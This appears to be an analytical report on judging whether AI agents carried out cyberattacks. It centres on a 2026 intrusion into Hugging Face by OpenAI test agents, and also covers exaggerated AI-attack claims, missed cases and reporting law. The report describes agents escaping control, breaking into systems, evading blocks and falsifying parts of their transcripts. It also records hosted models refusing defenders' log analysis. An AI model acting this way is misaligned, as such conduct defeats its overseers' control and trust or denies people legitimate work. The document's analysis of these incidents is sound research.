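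The count is also incomplete, because it includes only the actions Hugging Face could recover. It includes work the agents did elsewhere before they reached the company's systems, where they spent roughly two and a half days. Before comparing these rates with those of another intrusion, an investigator would have to check that both counts covered the same stages.

### What else supported the verdict

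The way the agents handled interruptions and failures was better evidence of autonomy. Each new sandbox started empty, but the agents rebuilt their tools, restored contact and carried on, according to the timeline passages quoted by skybrian. Most of the 17,600 actions achieved nothing, but when Hugging Face's systems blocked one channel, the agents switched to another, and they often returned to leads they had dropped.

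A scanner running a fixed script would be very unlikely to return to an abandoned lead because of later findings. A skilled human team could, but it would have had to keep doing so across thousands of failed attempts. The evidence therefore nearly rules out a scanner and makes a human team unlikely. Data on the time between each failure and the next attempt would further strengthen the evidence.

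The agents also searched for information about themselves. ZenML's *Forensic Analysis of an Autonomous AI Agent Security Breach* (2026) explains that they used code-search engines and Hugging Face's own services to look up names and markers from their own environment. Human intruders look up unfamiliar names on machines they have broken into, but they seldom need to find out where they themselves are working, so these searches are some of the most distinctive evidence in the case. Names in such searches might also lead an investigator to whoever is running the agents.

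Adrien Carreira, who worked on the timeline, told Forlini that the agent had made every destructive request to the cloud service as a dry run, a setting that simulates an action without carrying it out. This suggests the agent was exploring and did not mean to cause damage. Careful human testers use the same setting, so it hardly helps to tell an AI from a person, though it might have prompted investigators to ask whether they were looking at a test.

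Some of the evidence was available to outsiders without relying on OpenAI's or Hugging Face's account. HiddenLayer's *Field Artifacts from the July 2026 Agent Intrusion* reports that the security company's monitoring found two public repositories that the agents were using to store and pass on material. HiddenLayer catalogued 547 objects and retrieved 510, including the source code of tools from dozens of separately named families.

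### Models that refused to analyse the logs

Hugging Face used AI agents to analyse more than 17,000 recorded events, which let it finish in hours what would normally have taken days. It first tried leading models from commercial providers. The analysis involved submitting large numbers of real attack commands, and the providers' safeguards blocked the requests because they could not distinguish an investigator from an attacker. The company later identified the models as Anthropic's Opus and Fable. Forlini quotes it as saying that they "refused a large part of that work".

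The team switched to GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai, and ran it on its own machines. Running the model locally also kept the attacker's data and the stolen credentials inside the company.

The switch affected the quality of the evidence as well as the speed. The agents had encoded much of what they took, and noze reports that a simple search of the logs found only a quarter of the stolen secrets the team found after decoding. Without decoding, Hugging Face would have had a much shorter list of credentials to replace, and perhaps none that matched OpenAI's.

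Hugging Face recommends that defenders choose and test a model they can run themselves before they need it. Wolf, in WNYC's *OpenAI blamed a hacking event on its AI models gone rogue*, argues that defenders need wide access to models close to the frontier within hours or even minutes. Hugging Face also said its experience was not an argument against safeguards on hosted models, and the same refusals do obstruct some attackers. A provider can reduce this conflict by approving trusted defenders in advance, but OpenAI admitted Hugging Face to its programme for doing so only after the intrusion.

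Using a model to analyse the logs introduces another source of error. OpenAI's transcripts were so long that METR's investigators also had to delegate much of the reading to AI agents, which they describe as often unreliable. Investigators who do this should check a sample of the results against the original records by hand, especially any entry that supports the main conclusion, and publish how many errors they found.

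### How far one case can test the method

Hugging Face had much better evidence than most victims. While stopping the attack, it recovered some of the agents' own logs from an outside machine they had used as a base. According to the passage Schneier quotes, the company reconstructed the 17,600 actions from those logs and matched them with its own platform's records. The case is therefore mainly a test of judging autonomy from something close to a session log, and a much weaker test of doing so from server logs alone.

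OpenAI's account is also an imperfect reference. It comes from the company responsible, although a company has little reason to invent an admission this damaging. METR confirmed much of the agents' behaviour from OpenAI's data, but checking OpenAI's report was outside its remit. It also found that some activity was missing from the data and that agents had falsified small parts of about 7% of the transcripts. These problems are too small to cast doubt on the main conclusion, but they could matter to an investigator trying to establish who took a particular step.

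A single correct verdict is weak evidence that an attribution method is reliable. If one method is right in 95% of cases and another in 60%, a correct verdict is only about 1.6 times as likely from the first as from the second. To be 95% confident that a method's error rate was below 5%, an investigator would need 59 correct verdicts in a row.

Those cases would also have to include intrusions without AI. A company that blamed AI for every attack would have been right about this one too, so the case cannot show how often investigators mistake a person or a script for an agent. To measure that, researchers would need to give investigators logs of intrusions by people, scripts and agents without saying which was which.

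## When AI's role is overstated, and what that costs policy

Hugging Face was right that AI agents had broken into its systems. Other widely reported claims about AI attacks have been wrong or exaggerated, often because someone broadened a true claim.

### PromptLock

On 27 August 2025 the security company ESET announced that it had discovered the first AI-powered ransomware, which it named PromptLock. Ransomware is malware that locks or steals a victim's files so that criminals can demand payment. SecurityWeek's *PromptLock Only PoC, but AI-Powered Ransomware Is Real* explains that the samples came from VirusTotal, the public malware-scanning service. PromptLock sent fixed prompts to an open-weight OpenAI model, which wrote small scripts to search, copy or encrypt files.

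When it announced PromptLock, ESET (2025) called it a proof of concept but added that the threat was "very real". The same day, Witts (2025) reported in *First Known AI-Powered Ransomware Found By Security Researchers* that ESET had found PromptLock "in the wild", a phrase security researchers normally reserve for malware that attackers are using against real victims.

PromptLock had no victims. Md Raz, a doctoral candidate at New York University, had built it with colleagues to show that a language model could carry out a complete ransomware attack. NYU Tandon's *AI-Powered Ransomware That Sparked Concern Was NYU's Work* says ESET learned this two days after its announcement.

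ESET correctly found that PromptLock depended on a model, but treating the program as evidence of a crime was a mistake. Anyone can upload a file to VirusTotal, including a researcher who wants to see whether security products detect it, so an investigator also needs to find a victim, a ransom demand or an attacker's server.

On 3 September, ESET (2025) added the researchers' explanation to its report but still called the samples the first known case of AI-powered ransomware. That description is defensible if "ransomware" means a type of program, but many readers will think someone used the program to attack a victim.

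### The withdrawn ransomware paper

*Rethinking the Cybersecurity Arms Race*, an April 2025 working paper from the MIT Sloan School of Management (Siegel, Zeijlemaker and colleagues, 2025), attributed 80.83% of ransomware attacks to AI. It reported 2,811 attacks in 2023 and 2024, and counted the 2,272 carried out by groups that used AI. The paper does not report checking whether AI played a part in each attack. If a group had carried out 300 attacks and used a chatbot once to translate a ransom note, this method would attribute all 300 to AI.

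In the paper's own tables, 2,272 is exactly the sum of the attacks listed for eight groups, including LockBit and Akira. A later table gives yearly figures for ten groups, the same eight plus Play (340 attacks in 2024) and Medusa (199). Adding those two gives 2,811, the supposed total for all recorded ransomware over two years. The percentage therefore appears to be eight groups' share of the attacks by ten groups in a single year, and does not measure ransomware as a whole. The later table also labels all ten groups "AI associated", which would make the share 100%.

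The evidence that the groups used AI was sometimes very weak. For Akira, the researchers pointed to a web page whose title described the group as "poised to unleash AI-driven attacks in 2025", yet they counted the group's 314 attacks from 2024. They also cited WannaCry and NotPetya, two self-spreading programs from 2017, as examples of AI-powered attacks.

The claim grew stronger as people repeated it. In the body of the paper, the attacks came from groups "utilizing AI", but in the summary AI "drives" 80% of them. By September, *When Ransomware Meets AI* (Sivesind, 2025) said that AI had powered the attacks and that the statistic was based on real-world data.

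MIT Sloan later withdrew the paper and, according to Techzine's *Report on AI-driven ransomware gave misleading picture*, gave the accompanying blog post a more neutral title. TechRadar's *Well, that is awkward* names Kevin Beaumont and Marcus Hutchins among the paper's critics. Beaumont had also criticised Anthropic's report on GTG-1002.

### The outages of November 2026

Between 11 and 17 November 2026, failures disrupted email, banking and air travel. ABC News' *What to know about recent tech outages spurring cyberattack fears* (2026) lists most of them, with each organisation's explanation.

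| Date | Organisation | Explanation |
|---|---|---|
| 11 November | Microsoft | A hidden defect in an earlier network fix |
| 13 November | Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) | Work on new cables flooded an older system with data |
| 16 November | JPMorgan Chase | A software bug |
| 16 November | United Airlines | An unspecified technology issue |
| 17 November | Apple | An internal update |
| 17 November | Marriott | A technical issue with sign-ins |
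| 17 November | National Security Agency (NSA) | Problems during routine maintenance |

The Associated Press article *Tech outages are piling up, and AI is raising the stakes* (Grantham-Philips, Chan and Huamani, 2026) reports that the government and the companies all said there was no evidence of a link between the outages or of a cyberattack. Many people suspected one anyway. Senator Josh Hawley said it would be "the greatest coincidence in the history of the world" if the outages were unconnected.

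A cluster like this can occur by chance. Suppose large organisations suffer an average of two newsworthy outages a week, at random (the rate is invented for illustration). Seven or more would then occur in about one week in 220, which gives a 21% chance of at least one such week each year. Reporters also look harder for outages after the first few, so a cluster can seem larger than it is. Even if the outages share a cause, it may be that many organisations are installing urgent fixes at once, rather than an attack.

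AI did play an indirect part in at least one case. The director of national intelligence, Jay Clayton, said some NSA systems had failed to restart after staff patched the PHP flaws that researchers had found with AI's help. The claim "AI caused the outage" is true only in this indirect sense and does not mean that an AI attacked the NSA.

Homeland Security Secretary Markwayne Mullin blurred this distinction on Fox News when he said he believed the cause was "the SI", short for superintelligence, the administration's preferred term for AI. *Homeland Security chief floats AI as the cause of outages* (Lichtenberg, 2026) reports that Mullin was relying on an unnamed industry contact, who theorized that programs that write and repair code could overwhelm slower systems, which would be an accident. In the same interview, Mullin said he was 98% certain there was no cyberattack and called the incidents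 unrelated. Fortune nevertheless ran the story under a headline that described bank accounts and airline tickets as "under attack from rogue AI".

Suspected bots wrote about 30% of the posts promoting conspiracy theories about recent tech outages, according to an estimate by the monitoring firm PeakMetrics cited in *Bots amplified conspiracy theories and panic about recent tech outages* (Sabin, 2026). The rest came from accounts that did not look like bots, so bots were not the main source. During Microsoft's outage, speculative posts nearly tripled on the second day, when users still lacked a clear explanation. A prompt statement of what was known, even if incomplete, might have reduced the speculation.

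A real cyberattack also hit an unclassified CIA system that month. Grantham-Philips and colleagues could not establish who was responsible. Investigators should judge that breach on its own evidence, because its timing does not show whether AI was involved or whether the outages were attacks.

### Rival claims to be first

Several organisations have announced a "first" AI attack, and their claims can all be true because they describe different things.

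| Date | Claimed first | Important limit |
|---|---|---|
| August 2025 | Known AI-powered ransomware (ESET) | A research prototype with no victims |
| November 2025 | Reported AI-orchestrated espionage campaign (Anthropic) | People approved the main steps, and critics dispute the AI's share |
| May 2026 | Agent-driven intrusion that Sysdig's own team had captured | Sysdig inferred the agent from its behaviour |
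| July 2026 | Documented ransomware operation run end to end by an agent (Sysdig) | A person prepared the attack |
| November 2026 | Fully automated AI cyberattack (a headline about Google's findings) | The evidence covered finding and exploiting flaws, but not the whole intrusion |

The most careful wording is in Clark's May report, which limits the claim to what Sysdig's researchers had seen. Nobody can know that an attack was the first of its kind anywhere, since earlier ones may have gone unnoticed.

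The July case, which Sysdig named JADEPUFFER, shows how quickly such limits disappear. HSToday's *The ‘First’ AI-Run Ransomware Attack Still Needed a Human to Begin* quotes coverage that described the attack as running "without any human oversight". But according to Silicon Canals, a person had chosen the target, set up the servers and supplied credentials. The attack could still be autonomous despite this preparation. A stronger objection is that the agent did not carry out every step, as CyberScoop's *Sysdig clocks first documented case of agentic ransomware* reports.

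### Who benefits from overstatement

Security vendors can use a frightening new threat to sell products. Two of the four people who wrote the MIT Sloan paper worked for Safe Security, a security company, and the paper urged executives to adopt AI-enabled defences. Hutchins says researchers at other companies have told him that marketing staff changed their articles until the researchers no longer agreed with the conclusions.

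AI companies have reasons both to overstate and to play down AI's role in an attack. A report that a model did the work of a team of hackers advertises the model's capabilities and may support rules that burden competitors, but it also invites lawsuits and restrictions on the company's own products. Victims may prefer describing an unprecedented AI attack to admitting that they left a known flaw unpatched. The press is usually more interested in an attack involving AI than in another stolen password. Much of the exaggeration can also be in the headline. Mathis (2026) titled an article about the November failures *Are AI-driven outages the new normal?*, although no organisation had blamed its failure on AI running or attacking its systems.

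Readers have most reason to ask for the underlying records when the organisation making the claim also sells the remedy.

### Two sceptical accounts

In MalwareTech's *Machine Speed is a lie* (September 2026), Marcus Hutchins, who stopped the WannaCry outbreak in 2017, argues that attacks moved at machine speed long before language models. The Morris Worm infected about 10% of the internet within a day in 1988. In 2003, the number of systems infected by SQL Slammer doubled every 8.5 seconds. A language model is slow by comparison because it has to generate each command.

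Hutchins accepts that people still run some important stages of an attack by hand, such as moving from one compromised computer to the rest of a company's network. Vendors warn that AI will speed up these stages, but he replies that attackers could already automate most of them with a simple script and have had little reason to, since their present methods work. The security company CrowdStrike measures "breakout time", the average time a criminal takes to get from the first foothold to another machine or to higher privileges. It fell to 29 minutes in 2025, but it had been falling since before ChatGPT appeared in late 2022, so the later decline is not by itself evidence that AI is speeding up attacks.

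Hutchins also doubts that AI products are the right defence. If staff take 30 minutes to isolate a machine and change stolen passwords, an attacker with a breakout time of 29 minutes will still reach other machines, even if an AI raises the alarm instantly. He would rather prevent password theft, give every machine a different administrator password, and stop ordinary computers from connecting directly to one another.

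Jiwon Lim made a related case in *Beyond Autonomous Attacks*, a commentary for the Center for Strategic and International Studies written some time after 7 April 2026. Lim identified three claims that the evidence did not support at the time: that AI was producing new malware and zero-day exploits at scale, that it had changed the basic methods of cybercrime, and that autonomous attacks were common. Lim's main example was a breach of nine Mexican government agencies, in which one operator used Claude Code and ChatGPT to work much faster but still directed every stage.

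#### What later incidents have overtaken

Lim's description of autonomous attacks as "largely aspirational" is out of date. In July, Hugging Face suffered an intrusion that nobody directed. UT Austin RSOC's *An AI ran a cyberattack campaign on its own* describes how the DeepSeek operator's agent picked its own targets after a single instruction. The agent's attacks failed, but Google found exploit_agent turning patches into attacks by November. These cases show that autonomous attacks are no longer hypothetical, but not how common they are.

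Lim also thought that moderately skilled groups would gain most, because less skilled criminals often could not recognise a model's mistakes. The attacker in the OALABS logs is a clear counterexample, having breached at least 14 companies by giving Claude and Codex vague instructions.

The claim about zero-days has held up better for attacks than for discovery. AI now finds previously unknown flaws in large numbers, but defenders made most of the well-documented discoveries, and evidence that attackers find such flaws at scale is still weak. Lim's point about basic methods has held up best. Even in the Hugging Face intrusion, the agents followed a "standard escalation shape" once inside, according to the company's finding, which Schneier quotes. They looked around, installed tools, set up a control channel and moved further into the network.

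One of Hutchins's arguments was already weak when he made it. He cited a test by the UK's AI Security Institute in which Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model, took over a simulated company network in three of ten attempts, although nobody was defending it. He estimated that each success cost $8,000 to $42,000 and concluded that criminals could hire people for less. But by then OpenAI's agents had broken into a real company, Hugging Face. Those agents mostly ran on an unreleased model, so they are limited evidence about ordinary criminals. That limitation doesn't apply to the OALABS attacker, who had also succeeded, using commercial products.

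His statement that AI-automated attacks were "extremely rare" is harder to assess. Findings by Microsoft and the FBI on ARTEX make it doubtful that this was true by November, though neither reported what share of all attacks used agents. His argument about speed remains sound. The Hugging Face intrusion was far slower than a worm, and the defences he recommends would hinder an agent as well as a person.

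### What overstatement costs

#### Money for basic defences

Hutchins and Lim both argue that fear of AI attacks draws money and attention away from basic defences. Hutchins thinks executives buy AI monitoring products so that they can keep postponing repairs to their networks. Lim warns that defenders who concentrate on AI-powered zero-days may be "preparing for the wrong fight". Neither gives figures to show that budgets have moved. The harm also depends on what organisations buy. A company that installs patches faster because it fears AI has spent its money well, even if the next attacker doesn't use AI.

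#### Cover for victims

Two documented attacks lend some support to the argument that AI gives victims an excuse, because the agents were new but used flaws that were already known. Campus Technology's *Cybersecurity Researchers Identify First Fully Autonomous AI-Driven Ransomware Attack* (2026) reports that the agent in the JADEPUFFER attack entered through a Langflow flaw that had been in the public catalogue since 2025. The Hacker News (2026) notes that the makers of marimo had fixed the flaw used in Sysdig's May case the month before.

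The claim that victims can use AI as an excuse is only an argument, because neither account describes a victim who escaped a fine, a lawsuit or an insurer's refusal by blaming AI. Regulators could guard against this excuse by asking when a fix became available and why the victim had not installed it, before asking who or what carried out the attack.

#### Restrictions on models that played no part

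When Hugging Face disclosed its intrusion on 16 July, it suggested that the agents might be running on an open-weight model, but they were not. A government that acted on this suggestion during the next five days could have restricted a class of models that had no part in the attack.

No documented restriction resulted from the mistake, but US officials were considering limits on open-weight models at the time. TechRadar reports that Suhail Doshi, a company founder, warned that hundreds of companies would "instantly die" under sweeping restrictions. The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists (2026) argues that a ban on Chinese models would also have prevented Hugging Face from using GLM-5.2, the model that helped it analyse the attack. The Hugging Face intrusion is not a good reason for restrictions, though there may be good reasons for some, since the Bulletin accepts that Chinese models could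 contain hidden backdoors.

#### Misjudged responses between states

The security writer Bruce Schneier asked readers to imagine that the model behind the Hugging Face intrusion had come from a Chinese company. "This would be an international crisis," he wrote. He also asked why US prosecutors had not charged OpenAI under the country's main computer-crime law.

The technical evidence in Schneier's hypothetical could be exactly the same. But American investigators would have needed the Chinese developer's transcripts to establish that nobody had directed the agents, and the developer might have refused to share them or its government might have forbidden it. Officials would then have had to decide whether the incident was an accident or a state-ordered attack, with much less evidence than OpenAI provided. They would be tempted to conclude that it was an attack because the model was Chinese,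 although a model's country of origin is weak evidence of who directed the agents or whether anyone did.

This cost is inferred from a hypothetical crisis rather than observed in a real one. The closest real evidence is how Chinese media covered the Hugging Face intrusion. ChinaTalk's *China on the Hugging Face Incident* describes some outlets presenting it as another case of dangerous American AI out of control, while others were more cautious and discussed what Chinese organisations should do. This evidence is limited because it shows differences in media coverage rather than a government's response, and the victim was not Chinese.

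During the November outages, a fabricated statement attributed to JPMorgan Chase's chief executive fuelled false rumours that North Korean and Russian hackers had caused the banking problems. Sabin reports no retaliation, and officials publicly denied that there had been an attack. Congressional leaders asked for briefings, and Mathis reports panic-buying, but the outages alone could have caused both.

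### The case for early warnings

Investigators cannot always wait for complete evidence. If Hugging Face had waited to publish its account until it could name the model, other organisations would have started checking their own systems later.

PromptLock also turned out to be a reasonable warning. NYU Tandon's *The crazy, true story behind the first AI-powered ransomware* reports that Raz expected real attackers to be developing something similar already. Less than a year later, Sysdig described JADEPUFFER. ESET could have given the same warning by saying it had found a working design and no sign of an attack, without claiming to have discovered ransomware.

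How much evidence a warning needs depends on how people will respond to it. If a response costs *C* and would prevent a loss of *L*, it is worthwhile when the probability that the warning is true exceeds *C*/*L*. A company that can check its logs and install a patch for $2,000 to prevent an attack that would cost it $200,000 should act on a warning with more than a 1% chance of being true. A government considering a ban that would cost $50 million and prevent $60 million in losses should act only if the probability is above 83%.

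The calculation leaves out the harm from repeated false alarms, which can lead people to ignore a true one. It still explains why the same report may justify an urgent patch but not a ban or an accusation against another country. A patch is useful even if the attacker turns out to be a person, but a restriction on the wrong model needs some other justification.

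## When AI's role is missed, and what that costs policy

Critics can correct an exaggerated claim about AI because somebody has published it. But if investigators miss AI's part in an attack, they record the incident as an ordinary break-in, and few people have a reason to look at it again.

Nobody knows how often AI's role in an incident is missed. After the Hugging Face intrusion, AI companies searched their own records for similar events. Platkin LLP's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026), filed for four nonprofits against five AI developers, cites reports that the companies were investigating dozens, then hundreds, then thousands of cases in which models had acted without human control. In one case, an agent entered an Australian government healthcare database without permission, and in another, an agent sent a false report to the Philadelphia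 police. The growing count suggests that many of these events went unnoticed when they happened, though the plaintiffs have an interest in making the problem look large, and cases under investigation may turn out to be harmless.

### Why AI use goes unrecorded

An attacker who runs an open-weight model need not leave a record with any provider. If the attacker uses a hosted model, the provider may have a record, but the victim does not know which provider to ask, and the provider may not know there was a victim.

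The victim's own records can also disappear. If a company keeps detailed logs for 30 days and discovers an intrusion after 45, it has lost the first 15 days, including the timing of the attacker's early commands, which might have been its best evidence of an AI agent. Attackers also delete records. The Indian Cyber Crime Coordination Centre (I4C), part of the home ministry, warned that criminals were using AI agents to hack financial systems and erase digital evidence (Ranjan, 2026, *MHA’s I4C warns banks, fintech firms of AI-powered cyberattacks and machine-speed fraud*).

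For incident responders, removing the intruder and restoring service are more urgent than attribution. Knowing that an AI agent chose the commands seldom changes which passwords they must replace, so they may stop investigating once they have contained the breach. The quickest fix is often to wipe and rebuild a machine, which destroys any session log on it.

Even when investigators find good evidence of AI use, legal advice may lead a company never to publish it. Alston & Bird's *How AI Is Changing the Incident Response Landscape* (2026), an advisory from a US law firm, notes that traditional forensic processes do not capture prompt logs, model outputs or reasoning steps. It tells companies' lawyers to structure investigations so that attorney-client privilege, which keeps legal communications confidential, covers such evidence.

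Some attacks look like ordinary business activity. In November, India's computer emergency response team, CERT-In, described attackers who altered business records or approvals so that a company's own systems paid them. IANS's *CERT-In warns of AI-driven cyberattacks targeting payment systems across sectors* (2026) reports that such activity is hard to detect immediately because it uses trusted systems and established procedures. A bank that finds a false supplier record months later may blame an employee and never investigate how an intruder got in.

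If a reporting form has no question about AI, an investigator may leave out what the team found about AI's role, and anyone who counts the forms later may treat the case as an attack without AI.

### "No evidence of AI" and "evidence of no AI"

"No evidence of AI" means that investigators have found no sign of it, perhaps because they did not look. This differs from "evidence of no AI", which makes AI use less probable. An unsuccessful search provides such evidence only to the extent that it would have detected AI use if there had been any.

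Suppose investigators start with a 30% probability that an agent ran the steps, and that their search never raises a false alarm. If the search detects an agent 20% of the time, finding nothing lowers the probability only to 26%. If it detects an agent 95% of the time, finding nothing lowers the probability to 2%. Investigators could truthfully write "no evidence of AI" in either case.

Before claiming that no agent ran the steps, investigators should have covered at least the following:

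- The whole intrusion, from the first entry to the last action, with failed commands and exact times.
- Copies of the compromised machines made before anyone wiped them, in case the attacker installed an agent there.
- The scripts, configuration files and outside servers that the attacker used, as far as investigators could recover them.
- Specific questions to the main model providers, with the answers and the records that each provider searched.
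- Positive evidence for another explanation, such as a reliably dated script that someone prepared before the attack.

The last item matters most, because the others cannot rule out the use of an open-weight model on a machine that investigators never recover. Investigators can almost never show that an attack was done without AI. A person who asks a chatbot to explain an error and then types the next command leaves the same traces on the victim's network as a person who looked up the answer in a manual.

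### What missed cases cost

When victims miss AI's role in an attack, other targets are warned late. In a campaign against Indian financial firms, CERT-In found that AI agents had cut the time between the first break-in and the final harm from days to a few hours, according to The Hacker News' *AI-Assisted Cyberattacks Trigger Unauthorized Payments at Indian Banks and Fintech Firms* (2026). A bank that reviews unusual activity once a day might stop the slower attack but not the faster one. If the first victims record the attack as ordinary fraud, other banks have no reason to review activity more often.

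Providers also won't know to close an attacker's account if their monitoring misses the attacker and no victim mentions AI, so the attacker can keep using it.

Safety thresholds that depend on observed misuse can fail when investigators miss AI's role. Suppose a developer plans to restrict a model once investigators confirm its use in ten intrusions in a quarter. Attackers use the model in 40, but investigators recognise AI's role in only one in five, so the developer counts eight and leaves the model unrestricted. A lower threshold would help only if somebody knew what share of cases investigators miss. It is safer to base restrictions on tests of what a model can do as well as on observed misuse.

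Insurers and forecasters who miss AI's role can underestimate future losses even when their current totals are right. Suppose an insurer pays 100 claims for agent-run attacks at $1 million each and 400 claims for other attacks at $500,000 each, a total of $300 million, but its records wrongly list half of the agent-run attacks as ordinary. If the number of agent-run attacks then doubles, the insurer will expect to pay $350 million but will actually pay $400 million.

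Finally, a victim who believes a human criminal broke in has no reason to hold an AI developer responsible. Hugging Face learned whose agents had entered its systems only after OpenAI found the stolen credentials. That discovery made it possible for a public authority to take OpenAI to court.

### California's suit against OpenAI

California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI on 16 November 2026 in San Francisco Superior Court. His *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that OpenAI tested models it knew to be dangerous in a flawed environment, without proper oversight, and misled the public about its precautions. The complaint calls the Hugging Face attack "entirely foreseeable".

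*California is suing OpenAI over its ‘rogue’ AI agent hack* (Lecher, 2026) reports that the state wants the court to impose civil penalties and make OpenAI change its practices. *California AG Sues OpenAI For 'Public Nuisance'* (Barmann, 2026) reports instead that the suit seeks monetary damages, but the complaint's title does not list them. The difference matters to victims because damages, unlike civil penalties, would compensate them.

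OpenAI has acknowledged that its agents broke into Hugging Face, so the state does not have to prove AI's role, but it still has to prove other things under two laws.

The Unfair Competition Law covers any unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practice. The state's strongest evidence may be OpenAI's public assurances about monitoring and secure test environments, which it can compare with what happened. The California Attorney General lists a maximum penalty of $2,500 per violation under this law. If the court counted each of the roughly 80 losses of control mentioned in the complaint as one violation, the maximum would be about $200,000, which is trivial for OpenAI. It would be far higher if the court counted each person OpenAI misled. The order for OpenAI to change its practices may therefore matter more than the money.

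The other claim is public nuisance. Judicial Council of California's *CACI No. 2020. Public Nuisance* (2025), a model jury instruction, requires proof that the defendant created a harmful condition or allowed one to exist. Under the statute reproduced in OpenJurist's *Cal. Civ. Code § 3480*, a public nuisance must affect a whole community or "any considerable number of persons" at the same time. California courts have applied public nuisance law to products. LexPlug's *People v. Conagra Grocery Prods. Co* summarises a 2017 decision that held companies liable for promoting lead paint for use in homes. The companies had actual knowledge of the hazard, and their conduct was a substantial factor in causing it.

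Nuisance looks like the harder claim, because the Hugging Face intrusion ended in July and directly hit one company, whereas lead paint stayed on the walls of many homes. The state will probably have to persuade the court that OpenAI's continuing tests are themselves the harmful condition. Knowledge could also be difficult to prove. The complaint says OpenAI "ignored or missed" signs that agents had escaped, but only the ignored signs would help show that it knew. It is therefore important that the complaint separately alleges that OpenAI understood from the start how dangerous its models were.

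The case also shows how incidents can stay hidden from a regulator. According to the complaint, OpenAI admitted losing control of agents more than 80 times during testing but refused to give details of all the incidents it knew about. The state says it received public information, blog posts and redacted copies of a few dozen messages. *California sues OpenAI over AI agents' summer hacking spree* (Johnson, 2026) describes this as an accusation of obstruction. An OpenAI spokesman said that the suit "appears to single out OpenAI" over a problem that every major lab has identified, and that the company had engaged constructively with Bonta's office. Without the records, outsiders can't tell how many of these cases involved an attack on another organisation, since an agent can escape its operators' control without attacking anyone.

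### What Switzerland and India published

Governments have begun to report AI's role in attacks, but they have published little of their evidence. *Cyberattacks involving AI agents*, a notice from Switzerland's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) on 24 November 2026, announced the country's first confirmed cases. According to the notice, attackers had used agent frameworks and compromised the victim in every case known at the time.

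Two days later the centre's director, Florian Schütz, gave a different count. The Hacker News' *Switzerland Confirms AI-Assisted Cyberattacks Breached Critical Infrastructure Operators* (2026) reports five attacks, of which four succeeded. Three attacks targeted operators of critical infrastructure, and two of those succeeded without causing major disruption. The centre did not explain the change, but it may have learned of a failed attack after publishing the notice.

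The notice contains no logs or commands and does not explain how the centre established that agents took part. The centre shares technical indicators only with operators of critical infrastructure, so other companies can't search for the same attackers. The notice names ARTEX and CyberStrikeAI as examples of agents that people can reach online, but does not say that attackers used either in these cases. It describes the attacks as carried out "with the assistance of an AI agent", but also explains that such agents can plan and act independently. Readers therefore have to take the centre's word that agents were involved, and can't tell how much of each attack the agents ran.

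Four of the five reported attacks succeeded, but this doesn't show how often attacks by AI agents succeed overall. Some of the victims were small and medium-sized companies that reported voluntarily, and a company is more likely to notice and report a break-in than a failed attempt. The centre could have received the same five reports even if agents had attacked 1,000 Swiss organisations and failed at 996.

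Deccan Chronicle's *Cert-In* (2026) dates India's first warning to 9 October and lists lenders, payment companies and cryptocurrency exchanges among the targets. An update in early November used the name Crafty Falcon, which IANS's *CERT-In warns financial firms as AI-driven 'Crafty Falcon' cyberattacks escalate* (2026) applies to a campaign and The Hacker News applies to a group. The IANS article also reports that attackers timed their work for weekends and holidays, and returned to firms that had not fully fixed their weaknesses. The attackers used ARTEX and other widely available tools, which are not evidence of a single group.

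In its later advisory, CERT-In describes payment fraud through altered records, then reports that separate searches had found agent frameworks in use against companies, government bodies and universities. The Hacker News connected the two in its headline, which said that AI-assisted attacks triggered the payments. CERT-In did make that link for the earlier campaign, in which it credited agents with speeding up the attacks, but the link is less clear for the cases in the later advisory.

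CERT-In described the attackers' methods in some detail, including changes to scripts after errors or blocked attempts. Changes made within seconds would be good evidence of an AI agent, but the published accounts give no times. CERT-In did not name the victims or give a total for the losses. I4C said only that the unauthorised transactions came to several crore rupees (a crore is 10 million).

CERT-In also disclosed that AI agents under research and evaluation had exceeded their tasks and entered systems without permission. Like Hugging Face, Indian investigators therefore have to consider that an intrusion may have no hostile person behind it.

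Italy and Britain reported similar attacks in the same week as Switzerland. Italy's response team said it had observed agents breaking into large numbers of systems within hours, and Britain's cybersecurity agency reported a marked rise in AI-assisted attacks since September. Their agreement makes the general claim more credible, especially if each agency has its own cases. But the Swiss centre says it is in constant contact with international partners, so the agencies may be relying on some of the same information.

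### What incident-reporting law requires

Three laws matter most here. California's SB 53 covers frontier AI models, defined as those trained with more than 10^26 computing operations. The EU AI Act sets separate duties for high-risk AI systems and for the most capable general-purpose models. The Cyber Incident Reporting for Critical Infrastructure Act (CIRCIA) is a US law about cyberattacks in general.

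| Rule | Who reports | To whom | How soon | Must the report state AI's role? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53 | Developers of frontier models | California's Office of Emergency Services | 15 days after discovery; 24 hours, to a suitable authority, if death or serious injury is imminent | Yes, including whether the developer was using the model internally |
| EU AI Act, Article 73 | Providers of high-risk AI systems | The market surveillance authority where the incident happened | Usually 15 days; 10 for a death; 2 for serious disruption of critical infrastructure | Yes, because the duty depends on the AI system's link to the harm |
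| EU AI Act, Article 55 | Providers of general-purpose models with systemic risk | The EU's AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities | Without undue delay | Yes, in effect, because the duty concerns the model |
| CIRCIA, proposed rule | Many critical-infrastructure organisations | The US cybersecurity agency CISA | 72 hours after reasonably believing an incident occurred; 24 hours after paying a ransom | No separate question, though the report must describe the attacker's techniques |

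The table is based on SB 53 as California enacted it in 2025, the AI Act as the EU adopted it in 2024, and the rule that CISA proposed in April 2024. CIRCIA's reporting duty begins only when a final rule takes effect, and CISA missed its October 2025 deadline for issuing one. In November 2025, the European Commission proposed postponing the AI Act's rules for high-risk systems beyond August 2026. Organisations should check which dates and final wording now apply to them.

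These rules could leave AI's role in an attack unreported. Under SB 53, the 15 days start when the developer discovers the incident. Article 73 requires a provider to report once it has established a link between its system and the harm, or a reasonable likelihood of one. A developer that doesn't recognise its model's part in an attack may never become obliged to report it under either law. The victim would report to CISA under CIRCIA whether or not AI was involved, but the proposed rule would not specifically require the victim to say whether it was.

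SB 53 also covers fewer incidents than its term "critical safety incidents" might suggest. A loss of control counts only if it causes death or bodily injury. The law also covers theft of model weights that leads to injury or death, and harm from a catastrophic risk, which it defines as more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage. The remaining category covers a model that deceives its developer to get around controls, if this happens outside a test designed to provoke it and shows a materially greater catastrophic risk. The Hugging Face intrusion caused no known injuries, so it would have to fit that last category. A criminal's use of a commercial model to rob 14 companies would probably fit none of the categories.

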